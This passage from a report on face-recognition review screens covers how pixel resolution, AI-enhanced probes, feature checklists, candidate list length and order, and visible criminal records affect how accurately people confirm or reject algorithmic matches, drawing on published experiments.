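| 15 | 54.3% | 62.5% | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 44.0% | 57.4% | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 29.0% | 42.7% | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

Certainty here is the average of the answers, counting a plain "yes" or "no" as 1, "probably" as one half and "unsure" as zero. It fell by less than nine points while accuracy fell by thirty. Participants also answered faster on the worst images, in about 4.5 seconds instead of 5.8.

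The 35.9% accuracy at 5 pixels can fall below the 50% expected from guessing because "unsure" answers and timeouts counted as wrong. Certainty was 70.7%, so at most 29.3% of answers were "unsure". If the share was that high, reviewers who chose an answer other than "unsure" were right 35.9/70.7, or 51%, of the time, and if it was lower, they did worse. At 10 pixels, the same calculation puts these reviewers' accuracy between 51% and 66%. The 5-pixel images were therefore useless to reviewers, while the 10-pixel images may have retained a little information.

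ArcFace judged 95.3% of the pairs correctly at 10 pixels. An untrained reviewer who overruled it on those images would usually have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. At 5 pixels, neither the reviewer nor ArcFace could be relied on to catch a false match, and ArcFace accepted about two-thirds of the different-person pairs as matches.

Each pair appeared at only one resolution, so some of the difference between the rows may come from some faces being harder to match than others. The study had no full-resolution condition, so it did not measure how much accuracy people had already lost at 30 pixels. The loss may have been small, since Merino and colleagues cite a score of 66% for untrained people on the Kent Face Matching Test, which uses good but less uniform photographs. The shrunken mugshots were frontal and evenly lit, which makes them easier to match than a real CCTV still with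 the same number of pixels.

Trained people also need enough pixels. In an experiment by Norell and colleagues, reviewed by Merino and colleagues, forensic experts scored 94% to 99% on the best surveillance images and 45% to 54% on the worst. Unlike the untrained participants in *Peepers & Pixels*, the experts gave much less certain answers as image quality fell.

### When to warn and when to refuse

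Judging by the certainty figures, a quick reviewer, unlike a facial examiner, probably won't check whether an image is good enough to compare, so the software should check first. The following rule combines the results above with two limits from technical standards that Merino and colleagues cite.

| Pixels between the eyes in the original file | What the screen should do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | Give no warning about resolution | International and US standards put the boundary of low resolution at 50 |
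| 25 to 49 | Note that fine detail may be missing | A European CCTV standard sets a minimum of 25 |
| 15 to 24 | Warn prominently, and ask for other evidence before anyone acts on a "same" answer | Untrained people got 58% to 64% of hard pairs right |
| Fewer than 15 | Withhold the "same" and "different" answers, and ask for a better image | Accuracy was close to half at 10 pixels and lower at 5 |

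The study tested no resolutions between 10 and 15 pixels. A minimum of 15 is the cautious choice, because it is the lowest tested resolution at which participants were right clearly more than half the time, and real stills usually have other faults. With this limit, the screen will reject some images that a good reviewer could have matched. When it rejects an image, the agency may still keep the system's result as an unconfirmed lead, but its records should not show that a person has checked it.

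Withholding the answer also has an advantage over a warning, which the reviewer may miss or ignore. The software must count pixels in the original image, because someone may have enlarged a 10-pixel face and saved it with 100 pixels between the eyes. A face with 60 pixels between the eyes may pass the check and still be too blurred to compare, so the reviewer needs a way to reject it.

### Edited and AI-enhanced probes

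Before a search, an operator may brighten the probe, sharpen it, or use software that replaces a missing or hidden part of the face. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Image Processing to Improve Automated Facial Recognition Search Performance* (2024) describes such steps, which are meant to maximize the chance that the search returns a candidate. The standard expressly excludes the steps needed for a manual examination. An edit that helps an algorithm find a face may therefore be unsuitable for the person who has to judge the result.

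AI enhancement carries a particular risk because it can turn a blurred face into a convincing portrait by adding details learned from many sharp faces. In the example of the mole, the small picture fits marked skin and plain skin equally well, so the faces in the program's training data determine which one appears. A reviewer who sees a crisp eyelid or nostril cannot tell whether the camera recorded it.

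The search system ranks candidates by their similarity to the edited image, so the top candidate may share the features that the editing program invented. If the reviewer compares the candidate with the edited image, those features will seem to confirm the match.

The original probe should be the main image beside the candidate. A smaller copy of the edited version can appear next to the original, with a list of the edits and a permanent label such as "AI-enhanced: some facial detail is not from the camera". If the resemblance is visible only in the edited version, the reviewer should not answer "same". This rule is based on reasoning and on the limited scope of the ASTM standard. It matters in practice because police have searched with heavily edited probes.

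Combining several video frames is different, because each frame can contain detail that the others lack. Ritchie, White and Kramer (2018), in *Enhancing CCTV*, found that averaging several poor-quality images improves face identification. The operator has to be sure that every frame shows the same person, and the combined image still needs a label because it is not an original camera image.

### Several photographs of one person

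A database may hold more than one photograph of a candidate. Showing them together gives the reviewer some idea of how that face varies, which is part of what people know about a friend's face. White, Burton and colleagues (2014), in *Redesigning photo-ID to improve unfamiliar face matching performance*, asked 72 students to compare one photograph with one to four others, all of one person. Overall accuracy was 79.8% with one comparison photograph, 83.0% with two, 82.6% with three and 85.4% with four. Only the increase from one to two was statistically reliable. Making the students wait three, six or nine seconds before answering had no effect.

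With the array, students recognised more true matches but were no better at rejecting pairs of different people. The same was true when White and colleagues replaced the array with an average of twelve photographs. In a direct comparison, arrays of four worked better than averages for unfamiliar faces.

Ritchie and colleagues later suggested that the gain might be a change in response bias. In their first experiment, 31 people compared a photograph with one or four others. Four varied photographs, taken on different occasions, raised accuracy on same-person pairs from 84% to 91%, while four similar ones from a single video lowered it from 81% to 75%. Sensitivity (d') did not change reliably in either case, but response bias (c) did. It shifted further towards "same" with the varied photographs (from −0.06 to −0.26) and towards "different" with the similar ones (from 0.04 to 0.20). Seeing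 varied pictures of a face seems to make people accept more differences as normal for it, whether or not the other picture shows the same person.

The two studies disagree about whether there is a net benefit. White and colleagues' larger experiment found no extra false matches. Ritchie and colleagues showed each participant only five pairs per condition, too few to exclude a small gain. But other attempts to find a benefit have also failed, including one that paired a frontal view with a profile and another in which people compared photographs with a live person. *Unfamiliar face matching, within-person variability, and multiple-image arrays* (Sandford and Ritchie, 2023) found that any benefit depended on seeing the images simultaneously. Several photographs help more consistently when people have to remember a face. *Visual search performance in ‘CCTV’ and mobile phone-like video footage*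 reports a benefit for people searching a video for someone, but that task is closer to a CCTV operator's work than to that of a reviewer comparing two pictures on a screen.

Extra photographs therefore do little to stop reviewers from accepting lookalikes. They are most useful on a review screen for reducing missed matches when the main photograph differs from the probe in age or angle. One or two well-chosen pictures should be enough, such as one taken nearer the date of the probe or with the head turned the same way. In the experiments, participants knew that every picture in the array showed the same person. That isn't always true in a database, because someone may have filed a photograph under the wrong name or enrolled under a false one. The screen should show where each picture came from, and the reviewer should be able to question it.

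### A CCTV face beside a custody photograph

Suppose a shop camera above a doorway records a man with his head turned about 35 degrees to one side. In the original frame, his eyes are 18 pixels apart and his chin is 36 pixels below the eye line. The system returns a frontal custody photograph taken six years earlier, in which the eyes are 180 pixels apart and the chin is 320 pixels below the eye line.

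The screen shows the original still on the left and the custody photograph on the right, both cropped to the whole head. The software enlarges the still about nine times so that the height from eye line to chin is the same in both images. Matching the distance between the eyes would require enlarging it ten times, which is too much, because the turned head makes the eyes look too close together. Nine times is also slightly too much, because a camera looking down shortens the face, so the reviewer can adjust the size.

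The still has 18 pixels between the eyes, which puts it in the range for a prominent warning. The line beneath it reads: "18 pixels between the eyes. Shown at 9 times original size. Moles and fine lines may be invisible. Camera above the face, head turned." The custody photograph has its date and the words "frontal view" beneath it, and "6 years apart" appears between the two pictures. The reviewer knows from these notes not to treat a missing mole, a shorter-looking chin or a slightly heavier face as proof of a different man.

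The operator searched with a brightened copy of the still, which sits below the original in a smaller frame labelled "brightness increased for search". A second picture from the same custody visit sits below the custody photograph, with the head turned in roughly the same direction as in the still. Zooming in on the visible ear enlarges it in both main pictures. The reviewer can also release the link between the two pictures and move to the turned photograph, where the ear is easier to compare. The screen has no wipe or overlay button because the viewpoints differ too much.

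If the reviewer turns up the brightness, a small mark appears on the picture until they restore the original, and the record includes the setting. If the man had been farther from the camera, with only 12 pixels between his eyes, the screen would still show the two pictures, but it would replace the "same" and "different" buttons with a request for another frame and a link to the seconds of video before and after this one.

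## Guiding the comparison feature by feature

Untrained people usually look at two faces as wholes and decide within seconds. Facial examiners compare the faces one part at a time, a method called morphological comparison. An examiner describes a part, such as an ear lobe, in each image and notes whether the two descriptions agree. For each difference, the examiner considers whether the angle of the head, the light, an expression or the years between the photographs could have produced it. The examiner reaches a conclusion only after comparing the brows, nose, mouth, hairline, ears and marks and weighing the findings. *Facial comparison behaviour of forensic facial examiners* (Claydon, Fysh and colleagues, 2022) reports that one comparison typically takes hours or days.

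The method needs time to work. Phillips, White and colleagues (2015), in *Perceptual expertise in forensic facial image comparison*, found that examiners' advantage over other people was greatest when they could look for longer. The advantage seems to depend less on where examiners look. When Claydon and colleagues tracked the eyes of five British examiners, the examiners divided their gaze among the parts of the face much as untrained students did. The researchers suggest that examiners do better because they evaluate each feature systematically. That explanation remains tentative because the study had only five examiners, two of whom reliably beat the other groups when time was unlimited.

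### From the FISWG list to prompts on a screen

Examiners need a common vocabulary for the parts of a face, and FISWG's feature list provides one. The current version is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Facial Image Comparison Feature List for Morphological Analysis* (2026). It has three levels: components, characteristics and descriptors. Roughly, the ear is a component, its lobe is a characteristic, and the way the lobe joins the head is a descriptor. The list also covers the head and neck. Examiners who follow the standard must use every listed feature that is visible. Its "facial marks" include moles, freckles, birthmarks and dimples.

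The standard specifies which features to examine but not how to compare them. It lists them from the top of the face to the bottom rather than by importance, so a screen that copies the list doesn't show the reviewer which features matter most. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) says in a factsheet on the 2018 edition that assessors, reviewers and examiners all use the list, in varying degrees. A reviewer working quickly will need a much shorter version.

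Claydon and colleagues built a similar form by shortening the list that their examiners used in casework. Twelve features, from face shape and forehead to scars and blemishes, appeared beside each pair of photographs. Participants marked each feature "similar", "dissimilar" or "cannot compare", in a fixed order and without going back, and then decided whether the pair showed the same person. A review screen could also enlarge each feature in both photographs when its prompt appears, and it should let reviewers change earlier answers.

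### Rating every feature before deciding

The 30 students in that experiment judged 60.0% of pairs correctly in the first part of the session, with no form and no time limit, and 65.7% with the form. The examiners scored 76% both times. Claydon and colleagues take this as evidence that the form helped the students.

It is doubtful that the form itself caused the improvement. In the same session, the students also judged pairs without the form after looking at each for about 30 seconds, and they got 65.3% right. Sensitivity (d') was 0.81 in this condition and 0.85 with the form. The form may have helped only by making people look for longer, which a screen could also do by adding a short delay. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

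Towler, White and Kemp (2017) asked people to rate the similarity of 11 features, from 1 to 5, before each decision. Megreya and Bindemann (2018) summarise the results in *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy*. Rating features improved accuracy, while rating the faces for personality traits did not, so extra time with the faces doesn't fully explain the improvement. But people improved only on same-person pairs, and a screen meant to catch false matches needs to improve accuracy on different-person pairs. On those pairs people did slightly worse, though the drop could be due to chance. The benefit also disappeared with a second set of faces.

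The ratings were more useful for finding out which features matter. Towler, White and Kemp calculated how well each feature's rating predicted whether a pair showed the same person. Examiners got 89% of pairs right, and novices got 78%. The examiners' ratings of the ears and facial marks were the best predictors. Novices thought the eyes and face shape were more useful.

### Features that help and features that mislead

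In *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021) turned this finding into slides that take about six minutes to read. The first group read instructions to compare the ears and facial marks instead of looking at the face as a whole. Their slides also included the names of the parts of the ear and example pairs. A second group learned to rely on face shape and the mouth, and saw a graph with its labels swapped so that these features appeared most useful. A third group read about resolving conflicts.

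Megreya and Bindemann tested a simpler method with 60 students in Qatar. Halfway through the test, they told each student to focus on the eyebrows, the eyes or the ears. The table shows the Glasgow test results from the Sydney team's online experiment, which had 121 participants, and the results for Arab faces from the Qatar study.

| What people learned or heard | Experiment | Correct before | Correct after |
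|---|---|---|---|
| Compare ears and facial marks | Sydney | 81% | 86% |
| Compare face shape and mouth | Sydney | 81% | 74% |
| Nothing about faces | Sydney | 79% | 76% |
| Focus on eyebrows | Qatar | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Focus on eyes | Qatar | 86.7% | 83.2% |
| Focus on ears | Qatar | 82.8% | 74.8% |

(The changes for the eyes and for the group that learned nothing about faces could be due to chance.)

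The 6% gain reported in the Sydney paper is relative; accuracy rose by five percentage points. The gain came from different-person pairs and reflected better sensitivity rather than a greater readiness to answer "different", which makes it the most promising result for a review screen. The gain was smaller when one of the photographs was poor. Participants took the second test straight after the slides, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022), in *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, found a similar gain of about 5% when a mask covered the lower half of one face.

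The eyebrow instruction helped students recognise more same-person pairs (93.7%, up from 80.0%) but did not help them reject more different-person pairs. A second experiment in Qatar found the same result with new faces, but it had no comparison group without the instruction.

None of the three instructions helped the students in Qatar match Caucasian faces, which were of a different ethnic group from their own. Telling the students to focus on the eyes more than doubled their false matches, from 15.0% of different-person pairs to 34.3%.

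Several differences between the experiments could explain why the two teams disagree about ears. The researchers in Qatar cropped their photographs in a way that may have changed the outline of the ears. They also gave a one-line instruction to use a single feature, while the Sydney slides explained two features and showed how to compare them. The most useful features may also vary from one set of faces to another. Many photographs show little of the ears, and both ears were fully visible in only 26% of the Kent test pairs that Claydon and colleagues used.

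A cautious form would therefore start with facial marks and ears, then cover other features, and always offer "cannot compare". It should never tell reviewers to base a decision on a single feature. An agency also can't judge the form by asking its staff whether it helps. In Sydney, 91% of people who learned the useful features thought their accuracy had improved, but so did 86% of those whose training had made them less accurate.

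### What examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms get wrong

Some police forces recruit super-recognisers, people with exceptional natural ability to identify faces, instead of training staff to compare features. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) compared super-recognisers with examiners and neural networks on a test that European forensic institutes set for practitioners. The test had 20 difficult pairs of faces, 13 of the same person and seven of different people. Participants rated each pair from −5 (extremely strong support for different people) to 5 (extremely strong support for the same person), with 0 for "inconclusive".

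The 16 examiners scored 91.0%, the 37 super-recognisers 88.0%, the ten networks 87.6% and the 106 novices 76.2%. Each score is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair got a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, so guessing would give 50%. The differences among the top three groups were no larger than chance would produce. But the examiners spent an average of 8.7 hours on the test (26 minutes per pair), while the super-recognisers spent 1.1 hours (about three minutes per pair).

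Super-recognisers and examiners differed more in their errors than in their scores. Almost a third of the super-recognisers' errors were confident "same" answers (4 or 5) to pictures of different people, and the examiners made no such errors. Super-recognisers leaned strongly towards "same", while examiners favoured neither answer. Examiners answered "inconclusive" to 9.1% of pairs, often the ones that super-recognisers got wrong. Super-recognisers used that answer only 0.3% of the time.

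Towler, Dunn and colleagues nevertheless recommend super-recognisers for reviewing database searches, because they are fast and rarely miss the right person, and because further investigation can often eliminate a false match. They have some evidence for this, as seven super-recognisers got 76% of the passport candidate lists right, compared with 69% for examiners and 46% for students in the earlier study. The advice suits a police unit that checks every lead before acting on it. It is riskier where the reviewer's answer is the last check, because a super-recogniser may confidently accept a lookalike.

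The networks rated similarity differently from all the human groups. On same-person pairs, people and networks agreed somewhat about which faces looked most alike (an average rank correlation of 0.27). On different-person pairs the correlation was −0.19, so the pairs that people found least alike tended to get higher similarity scores from the networks. If this is true in general, some lookalikes that an algorithm wrongly matches will look plainly different to a person. Averaging the ratings of human experts and networks gave scores between 92% and 99%, usually better than combining people with people or networks with networks. This advantage could be lost if a screen teaches reviewers to judge faces the way the algorithm does, for example by showing heat maps of what it used.

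The experiment does not show that a reviewer can catch a system's errors. The negative correlation comes from seven pairs of faces, and the networks were open-source models rather than the commercial systems that agencies buy. The researchers averaged ratings that people and networks had given separately, so nobody in the study saw a network's answer and decided whether to overrule it. Reviewers mostly see pairs that a system has scored highly, and untrained people still accepted about one in five of the highest-scoring false matches in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues.

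### A lookalike pair on a short form

A licensing office searches its database with the photograph from a new application. The top candidate is a man who got a licence under another name four years ago. Both photographs are sharp, frontal and evenly lit, and the two faces look very much alike. The reviewer is inclined to answer "same", and the screen opens a form with six prompts. (The case is invented.)

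| Feature | New application | Older licence | Could photography or time explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial marks | No mole | Raised mole on the left cheek | Not light or blur, but make-up, retouching or removal could |
| Ears | Both lobes join the head directly | Both lobes hang free | No, at this angle and sharpness |
| Hairline | Hidden by a fringe | Visible | Cannot compare |
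| Eyebrows | Thin | Thick | Yes, plucking |
| Nose | Slightly broad | Slightly narrower | Yes, a closer camera |
| Mouth | Full lower lip | Full lower lip | No difference |

The eyebrows and nose give the reviewer little reason to choose either answer. The missing mole is better evidence that the photographs show different men, but a mole can be removed. If the mole had appeared on the other cheek, the reviewer would need to check whether one of the photographs was mirrored. The difference in ear lobes is the hardest to explain if this is the same man. Four years would not turn free lobes into attached ones, and an injury or operation would have had to change both. The reviewer should answer "different people", even though the faces look alike overall.

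If hair covered the ears in the new photograph, the mole would be the only evidence left. The reviewer could not then rule out that the applicant was the man on the older licence, and should conclude that these two pictures are not enough to decide.

### Time and the temptation to count

A long form takes a lot of time. The passport officers in the candidate-list study checked about 60 lists a day, with eight faces each, or 480 comparisons. If each answer takes three seconds, a form with twelve features and a decision takes 39 seconds per comparison, or more than five hours a day. A form with six features and a decision takes 21 seconds. If it opens only when a reviewer is about to accept a candidate, and that happens no more than once per list, it adds at most 21 minutes to the day.

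Opening the form only before a "same" answer focuses reviewers' effort where they can still stop a false match. It doesn't help a reviewer who has overlooked the right face, and it may encourage tired staff to answer "different" to avoid the questions. An agency would have to measure both false matches and missed matches to find out.

A long form may also lead reviewers to count similar features. Lookalikes agree on most features, because the system selected them for their resemblance, so a reviewer who counts will nearly always find more similarities than differences. Suppose that mouths look similar in 90% of same-person pairs and 80% of lookalike pairs. A similar mouth then multiplies the odds that a pair shows the same person by only 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. Eight such features, even if they were independent, would multiply the odds by 1.125<sup>8</sup>, or about 2.6.

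Suppose that an unexplained difference in the ear lobes occurs in 2% of same-person pairs, through injury or a reviewer's mistake, and in 40% of lookalike pairs. Finding this difference multiplies the odds that the images show the same person by 0.02/0.40, or one twentieth. If "same" and "different" were equally likely at the start, the odds after all nine features are 2.6/20, or nearly 8 to 1 in favour of different people, even though a simple count of the features would be eight to one in favour of the same person.

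These percentages are invented, and no experiment described here tested whether reviewers count in this way. The better results on same-person pairs in the studies by Towler, White and Kemp and by Megreya and Bindemann give some reason to worry that attending to features can make people more willing to see a match. The form should not display a total or a row of green ticks. It can instead end with a question about which difference would be hardest to explain if both pictures showed the same person, and the reviewer should have to answer it before choosing "same".

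## Arranging a list of candidates

A police search can return anything from no photographs to several hundred, and each may come with the person's arrest history, as Clare Garvie explains in a 2023 article for NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers. An agency can choose the list's length and order, the details beside each face, whether the faces appear together, and how the reviewer rejects them all.

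### How many candidates to show

Even a few extra faces make the task much harder. In *Face Matching Lineups*, Yuen (2024) asked 541 students to compare stills from staged crime videos with police-style photographs. Each student judged 14 single photographs and 14 sets of six, with no time limit and a button for "no match". With a single photograph, they recognised the culprit 83% of the time and made a false match 20% of the time. With six, they picked the culprit from 65% of the sets that included him or her, and picked a stranger from 59% of the sets that did not.

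The same strangers appeared in both tasks. A set of six strangers led students to make a false match 59% of the time, about three times the 20% rate for a single comparison, though they were about half as likely to pick any particular stranger (59% divided by six is about 10%). Six independent decisions with a 20% error rate would have produced at least one false match 74% of the time (1 − 0.8<sup>6</sup>), so treating the candidates as independent overstates the risk somewhat.

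Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested much longer lists. With 100 images, people made more false matches, found the right person less often, and were slower and less confident. This was true of experienced reviewers as well as beginners, so an agency can't rely on experience to make up for a long list. Correct answers tended to come quickly. When people couldn't find a match, they seemed to fall back on guessing, which suggests that a face picked after a long search deserves a second check.

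A longer list is still more likely to include the right person. The table uses invented rates to compare this benefit with the extra false matches in 1,000 searches for people who are in the database and 1,000 for people who are not. The reviewer wrongly accepts each of the five closest strangers 4% of the time, each of the next 15 strangers 1% of the time, and each of the next 80 0.25% of the time. For 20 candidates, the chance of at least one false match is therefore 1 − 0.96<sup>5</sup> × 0.99<sup>15</sup>, or about 30%.

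| Candidates shown | Lists that include the right person | Reviewer picks that person if present | People found | False matches when the person is not in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 850 | 80% | 680 | 185 |
| 20 | 920 | 75% | 690 | 299 |
| 100 | 960 | 65% | 624 | 426 |

Lengthening the list from five candidates to 20 helps the reviewer find ten more people but adds 114 false matches. Lengthening it from 20 to 100 adds another 127 false matches, and the reviewer finds 66 fewer people because they overlook the right face more often. If they still recognised 80% of the right faces on the list of 100, they would find 768 people, 32 more than the 736 found with a list of 20, with the same 127 additional false matches.

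The balance changes when the probe is poor. Suppose the right person is on only 300 of the lists of five, 440 of the lists of 20 and 660 of the lists of 100. With the same reviewer, the three lengths then find 240, 330 and 429 people. A detective who can check every lead might accept the extra false matches to find them. (A real reviewer would also do worse with a poor probe, so these figures flatter all three lengths.)

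No single list length will suit every search. A sensible default is to show about five candidates first and offer the next 15 only after the reviewer has answered "none of these" for the first group. The record should show how far down the list the reviewer went. This arrangement follows from the arithmetic but still needs testing, because reviewers reach the second group just after failing to find anyone, which is when people start to guess.

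### Rank order in fingerprint lists

Fingerprint systems also return ranked lists, and researchers have used these lists to test whether a print's position affects how examiners judge it. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) added 3,680 lists to the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners, who did not know they were in an experiment. Each list contained 10 or 20 prints to compare with a mark of medium or low quality. The researchers left the matching print out of about half the lists and put it first, near the top, near the bottom or last in the others.

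The paper's abstract reports that position affected how often examiners missed the match. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), the fuller account given to the US Justice Department, shows a less clear effect. Examiners failed to identify 26.2% of matching prints in first place, 28.3% near the top, 31.3% near the bottom and 26.3% in last place. These differences could be due to chance. Position mattered only in combination with speed. Examiners spent longest on the first print, and when they compared prints quickly, they were more likely to miss a match lower down.

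Examiners also made 49 false identifications in 55,200 comparisons, mostly of the first or second print on the list. In 37 of these, the examiner had declared more than one match on the same list, probably by double-clicking or pressing the wrong button out of habit. The other 12 were also concentrated at the top.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to position, because the prints at the top were probably also the most like the mark. Dror and Wertheim reject similarity as the explanation because some false identifications occurred on lists where the true match was further down, but an examiner can mistake a close lookalike for a match wherever the true match is. Their second experiment provides better evidence. They put some of the lists in random order, and false identifications were again concentrated near the top.

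Rank may influence face reviewers more than it influenced these examiners. Face reviewers work faster, and the effect on missed matches was strongest in quick comparisons. The examiners also had to judge every print, even after finding a match, whereas a face reviewer may stop at the first convincing candidate. But a reviewer can take in several faces at a glance, so a face in tenth place may get more attention than a fingerprint in tenth place. The fingerprint results are a good reason to test rank with faces, but not a basis for predicting how many errors it causes there.

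### Shuffling the candidates

The nearest test with faces comes from *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), in which 149 American adults each completed two short searches. Each search showed a still from a real surveillance camera with three candidates, all presumably innocent. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much each candidate looked like the person in the still, then chose one candidate or "none of them".

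In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates similarity scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants gave the candidate with 98 an average rating of 4.21, the one with 90 a 3.58 and the one with 84 a 3.20. But the scores did not affect whom participants identified. Of the 110 people who picked someone, 34.5% chose the candidate with the highest score, 31.8% the middle one and 33.6% the lowest. The candidate with 98 was always listed first, so the ratings may partly reflect position. An agency therefore can't use this experiment to decide between hiding the score and shuffling the list.

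Stewart and Kukucka suggest doing both, and Gibb and Riemen proposed the same for fingerprint lists in 2023. One objection is that rank carries information. Dror and Wertheim point out that when a fingerprint search succeeds, the match is usually the top candidate, so an examiner who concentrates on the top of the list may be using time well. Shuffling 20 candidates would put the match at position 10.5 on average.

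An incorrect rank can also mislead reviewers. In the second fingerprint experiment, the researchers moved the prints but left the scores in place, so a true match could have a low score beside it. Examiners missed more matches on these lists, although a third experiment found no such difference. The result doesn't show that shuffling harms accuracy, because the examiners had no reason to think that anyone had changed the order. It may not apply to reviewers who know that the order is random and see no scores.

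Rank is also less informative than it seems when nobody knows whether the person is in the database. Suppose the person is there in half of all searches, and when they are, the system ranks the right photograph first 90% of the time. The top candidate is then the right person in 45% of all searches. It is by far the best face to look at first, but it is still more likely to be wrong than right.

The screen can hide the system's ranking until the reviewer has recorded an answer, then show it and log any change to the answer. Shuffling the candidates in groups would save more of the reviewer's time. The five highest-ranked candidates would appear first, in random order, and the next 15 would follow in random order if the reviewer asked for them. The reviewer would still see the most likely faces early but couldn't tell which one the system ranked first. None of the studies described here tested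 this compromise.

### Criminal records and other personal details

In Stewart and Kukucka's other search, each candidate was shown with a randomly assigned biographical detail. One had convictions for similar crimes and was recently out on parole, one was already in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51.2% chose the man with similar convictions, 26.2% the prisoner and 22.6% the former coastguard. Of all 148 people who completed the search, 29% accused an innocent man whose photograph had been randomly paired with a criminal record for similar crimes.

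The record also seems to have changed how his face looked to them. They rated his similarity 3.53 on average, compared with 3.14 for the former coastguard. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence that the record affected their choices. Earlier experiments found similar effects. People judged an adult and a child to look more alike if they believed the two were related. Mock investigators thought a suspect looked more like a computer-made picture of the culprit after hearing that two witnesses had identified him.

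Biographies changed whom people picked and scores did not, but the search with scores showed only White men's faces and the search with biographies showed only Black men's. Most participants were White, so they probably found the Black faces harder to match. Harder judgements are easier to sway, so the criminal record might have had less effect on judgements of White faces, or the scores more effect on judgements of Black ones. Biographies may also be more persuasive than scores.

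The participants were members of the public who each did two searches, and many weren't paying close attention. Only 21 of them made fewer than two mistakes when asked which of six statements about the candidates were true. This could explain why 22 people accused the man who was in prison at the time. Professional reviewers would presumably read more carefully, but the criminal record might then influence them more. Real users aren't always well trained either. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government audit that found only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. They also cite an experiment in which irrelevant information swayed crime scene investigators as much as it swayed students.

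The screen should hide criminal records, names and addresses while the reviewer compares faces. It should still show the date of each photograph and the person's age at the time. A prison record that rules a candidate out is important evidence, but an investigator can check it after the comparison.

Keeping the two steps apart also stops people from counting the same fact twice. Suppose a relevant conviction doubles the odds that a candidate is the culprit. If the conviction sways the reviewer by that much, and a detective then combines it with the reviewer's "same" answer as though the two were independent, the conviction quadruples the odds.

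### Together or one at a time

Two theories of eyewitness line-ups give opposite advice about showing faces together. The older theory holds that a witness who sees all the faces at once tends to choose whoever looks most like the culprit, even if the likeness is poor, and that showing them one at a time should make the witness compare each face with memory. Stewart and Kukucka apply this argument to face recognition when they recommend showing candidates one at a time.

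Yuen describes a rival account, diagnostic feature detection theory, according to which seeing the faces together helps a witness notice and ignore the features they share. If everyone in the line-up has a beard because the witness described one, the suspect's beard doesn't distinguish him from the others. A candidate list seems to offer the same opportunity. A face search may return 20 men with a broad nose and heavy brows because the probe has both, and a reviewer who sees only one of them may give those features too much weight.

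Neither theory was developed for a task in which the culprit's picture stays on the screen. Showing faces one at a time does not rule out false matches either, since participants in the eyewitness test by Argueta and colleagues saw the photographs that way and still picked many strangers. None of the experiments described here compared the two layouts for reviewers who had both faces in front of them.

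A more practical reason to show candidates one at a time for the actual decision is picture size. Twenty photographs on one screen have to be small, and a reviewer can't examine an ear lobe in a thumbnail. The reviewer can instead view each candidate beside the probe at full size, give a provisional answer, and then see all the candidates not ruled out together on one page. The reviewer can then see which features they share, having already looked at each one separately. This design combines the two theories but has not been tested directly.

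### Making it easy to answer "none of these"

A "none" button is necessary, but people don't use it often enough. In both of Stewart and Kukucka's searches, most participants accused one of the innocent candidates instead. Yuen told students in advance that a suspect might be innocent, and they still picked someone from most of the sets of six strangers.

Eyewitness researchers recommend reminding the witness that the culprit may not be in the line-up. Stewart and Kukucka propose extending this reminder to candidate lists. It is easy to add, but Yuen's result suggests that it won't be enough. A more specific message may work better, such as "In about half of our searches, the right person is not on the list", if the agency has measured that figure and keeps it up to date. The specific message could also make reviewers miss more true matches, so the agency should count both missed matches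 and false matches before and after adding it.

If picking a face takes one click and rejecting a list takes 20, a tired reviewer has a reason to pick someone. The screen can remove that incentive by requiring a mark on every candidate before the reviewer can either pick a face or reject the list. Marking 20 faces at three seconds each takes a minute. It would also reveal whether a second candidate looks as convincing as the first.

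To guard against slips like those that probably occurred in the fingerprint experiment, the "same" and "different" buttons should be well apart, the software should ignore a second click that follows immediately, and the reviewer should have to confirm a match on a separate page. The fingerprint examiners knew that no list could contain two matching prints, so a double identification exposed the mistake. But a face database may contain several photographs of one person or list the same person under two names. The reviewer therefore needs to be able to mark more than one candidate as the same person, and the software can ask whether that was intended.

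The reviewer's answer should refer only to the candidates shown. "None of these 20 candidates" is accurate, but "no match" may lead a colleague to think the person isn't in the database. Reviewers also need a separate answer for when the images are too poor to decide; otherwise their uncertainty will be recorded as a rejection.

### Adding faces of people known to be innocent

In a properly run eyewitness line-up, only one person is a suspect. The rest are "fillers", people whom the police know to be innocent. If the witness picks a filler, the police know that the witness is wrong, and nobody gets arrested. A candidate list lacks this protection because everyone on it is a possible suspect. Stewart and Kukucka quote a description of a line-up made up only of suspects as "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". They propose adding known-innocent faces to the list, such as those of similar-looking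 people who died before the crime.

Yuen tested whether fillers protect a suspect when people match faces rather than remember them. Each set of six faces represented one suspect and five fillers. If the students had spread their errors evenly over the six faces in sets without the culprit, they would have accused an innocent suspect in about 10% of line-ups, half the 20% rate for single photographs.

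But the errors were not spread evenly, because on average only about three of the six faces were plausible enough to attract many choices. If the innocent suspect was one of those three, the false accusation rate was 23%, slightly higher than with a single photograph. The next table shows how much the value of a "same" answer depends on this assumption. The culprit was present in half of the trials.

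| What the student saw | Share of identified suspects who were the culprit |
|---|---|
| One suspect | 82% |
| Six faces, one suspect, all equally plausible | 85% |
| Six faces, one suspect who is among the plausible ones | 74% |
| Six faces, all suspects | 54% |

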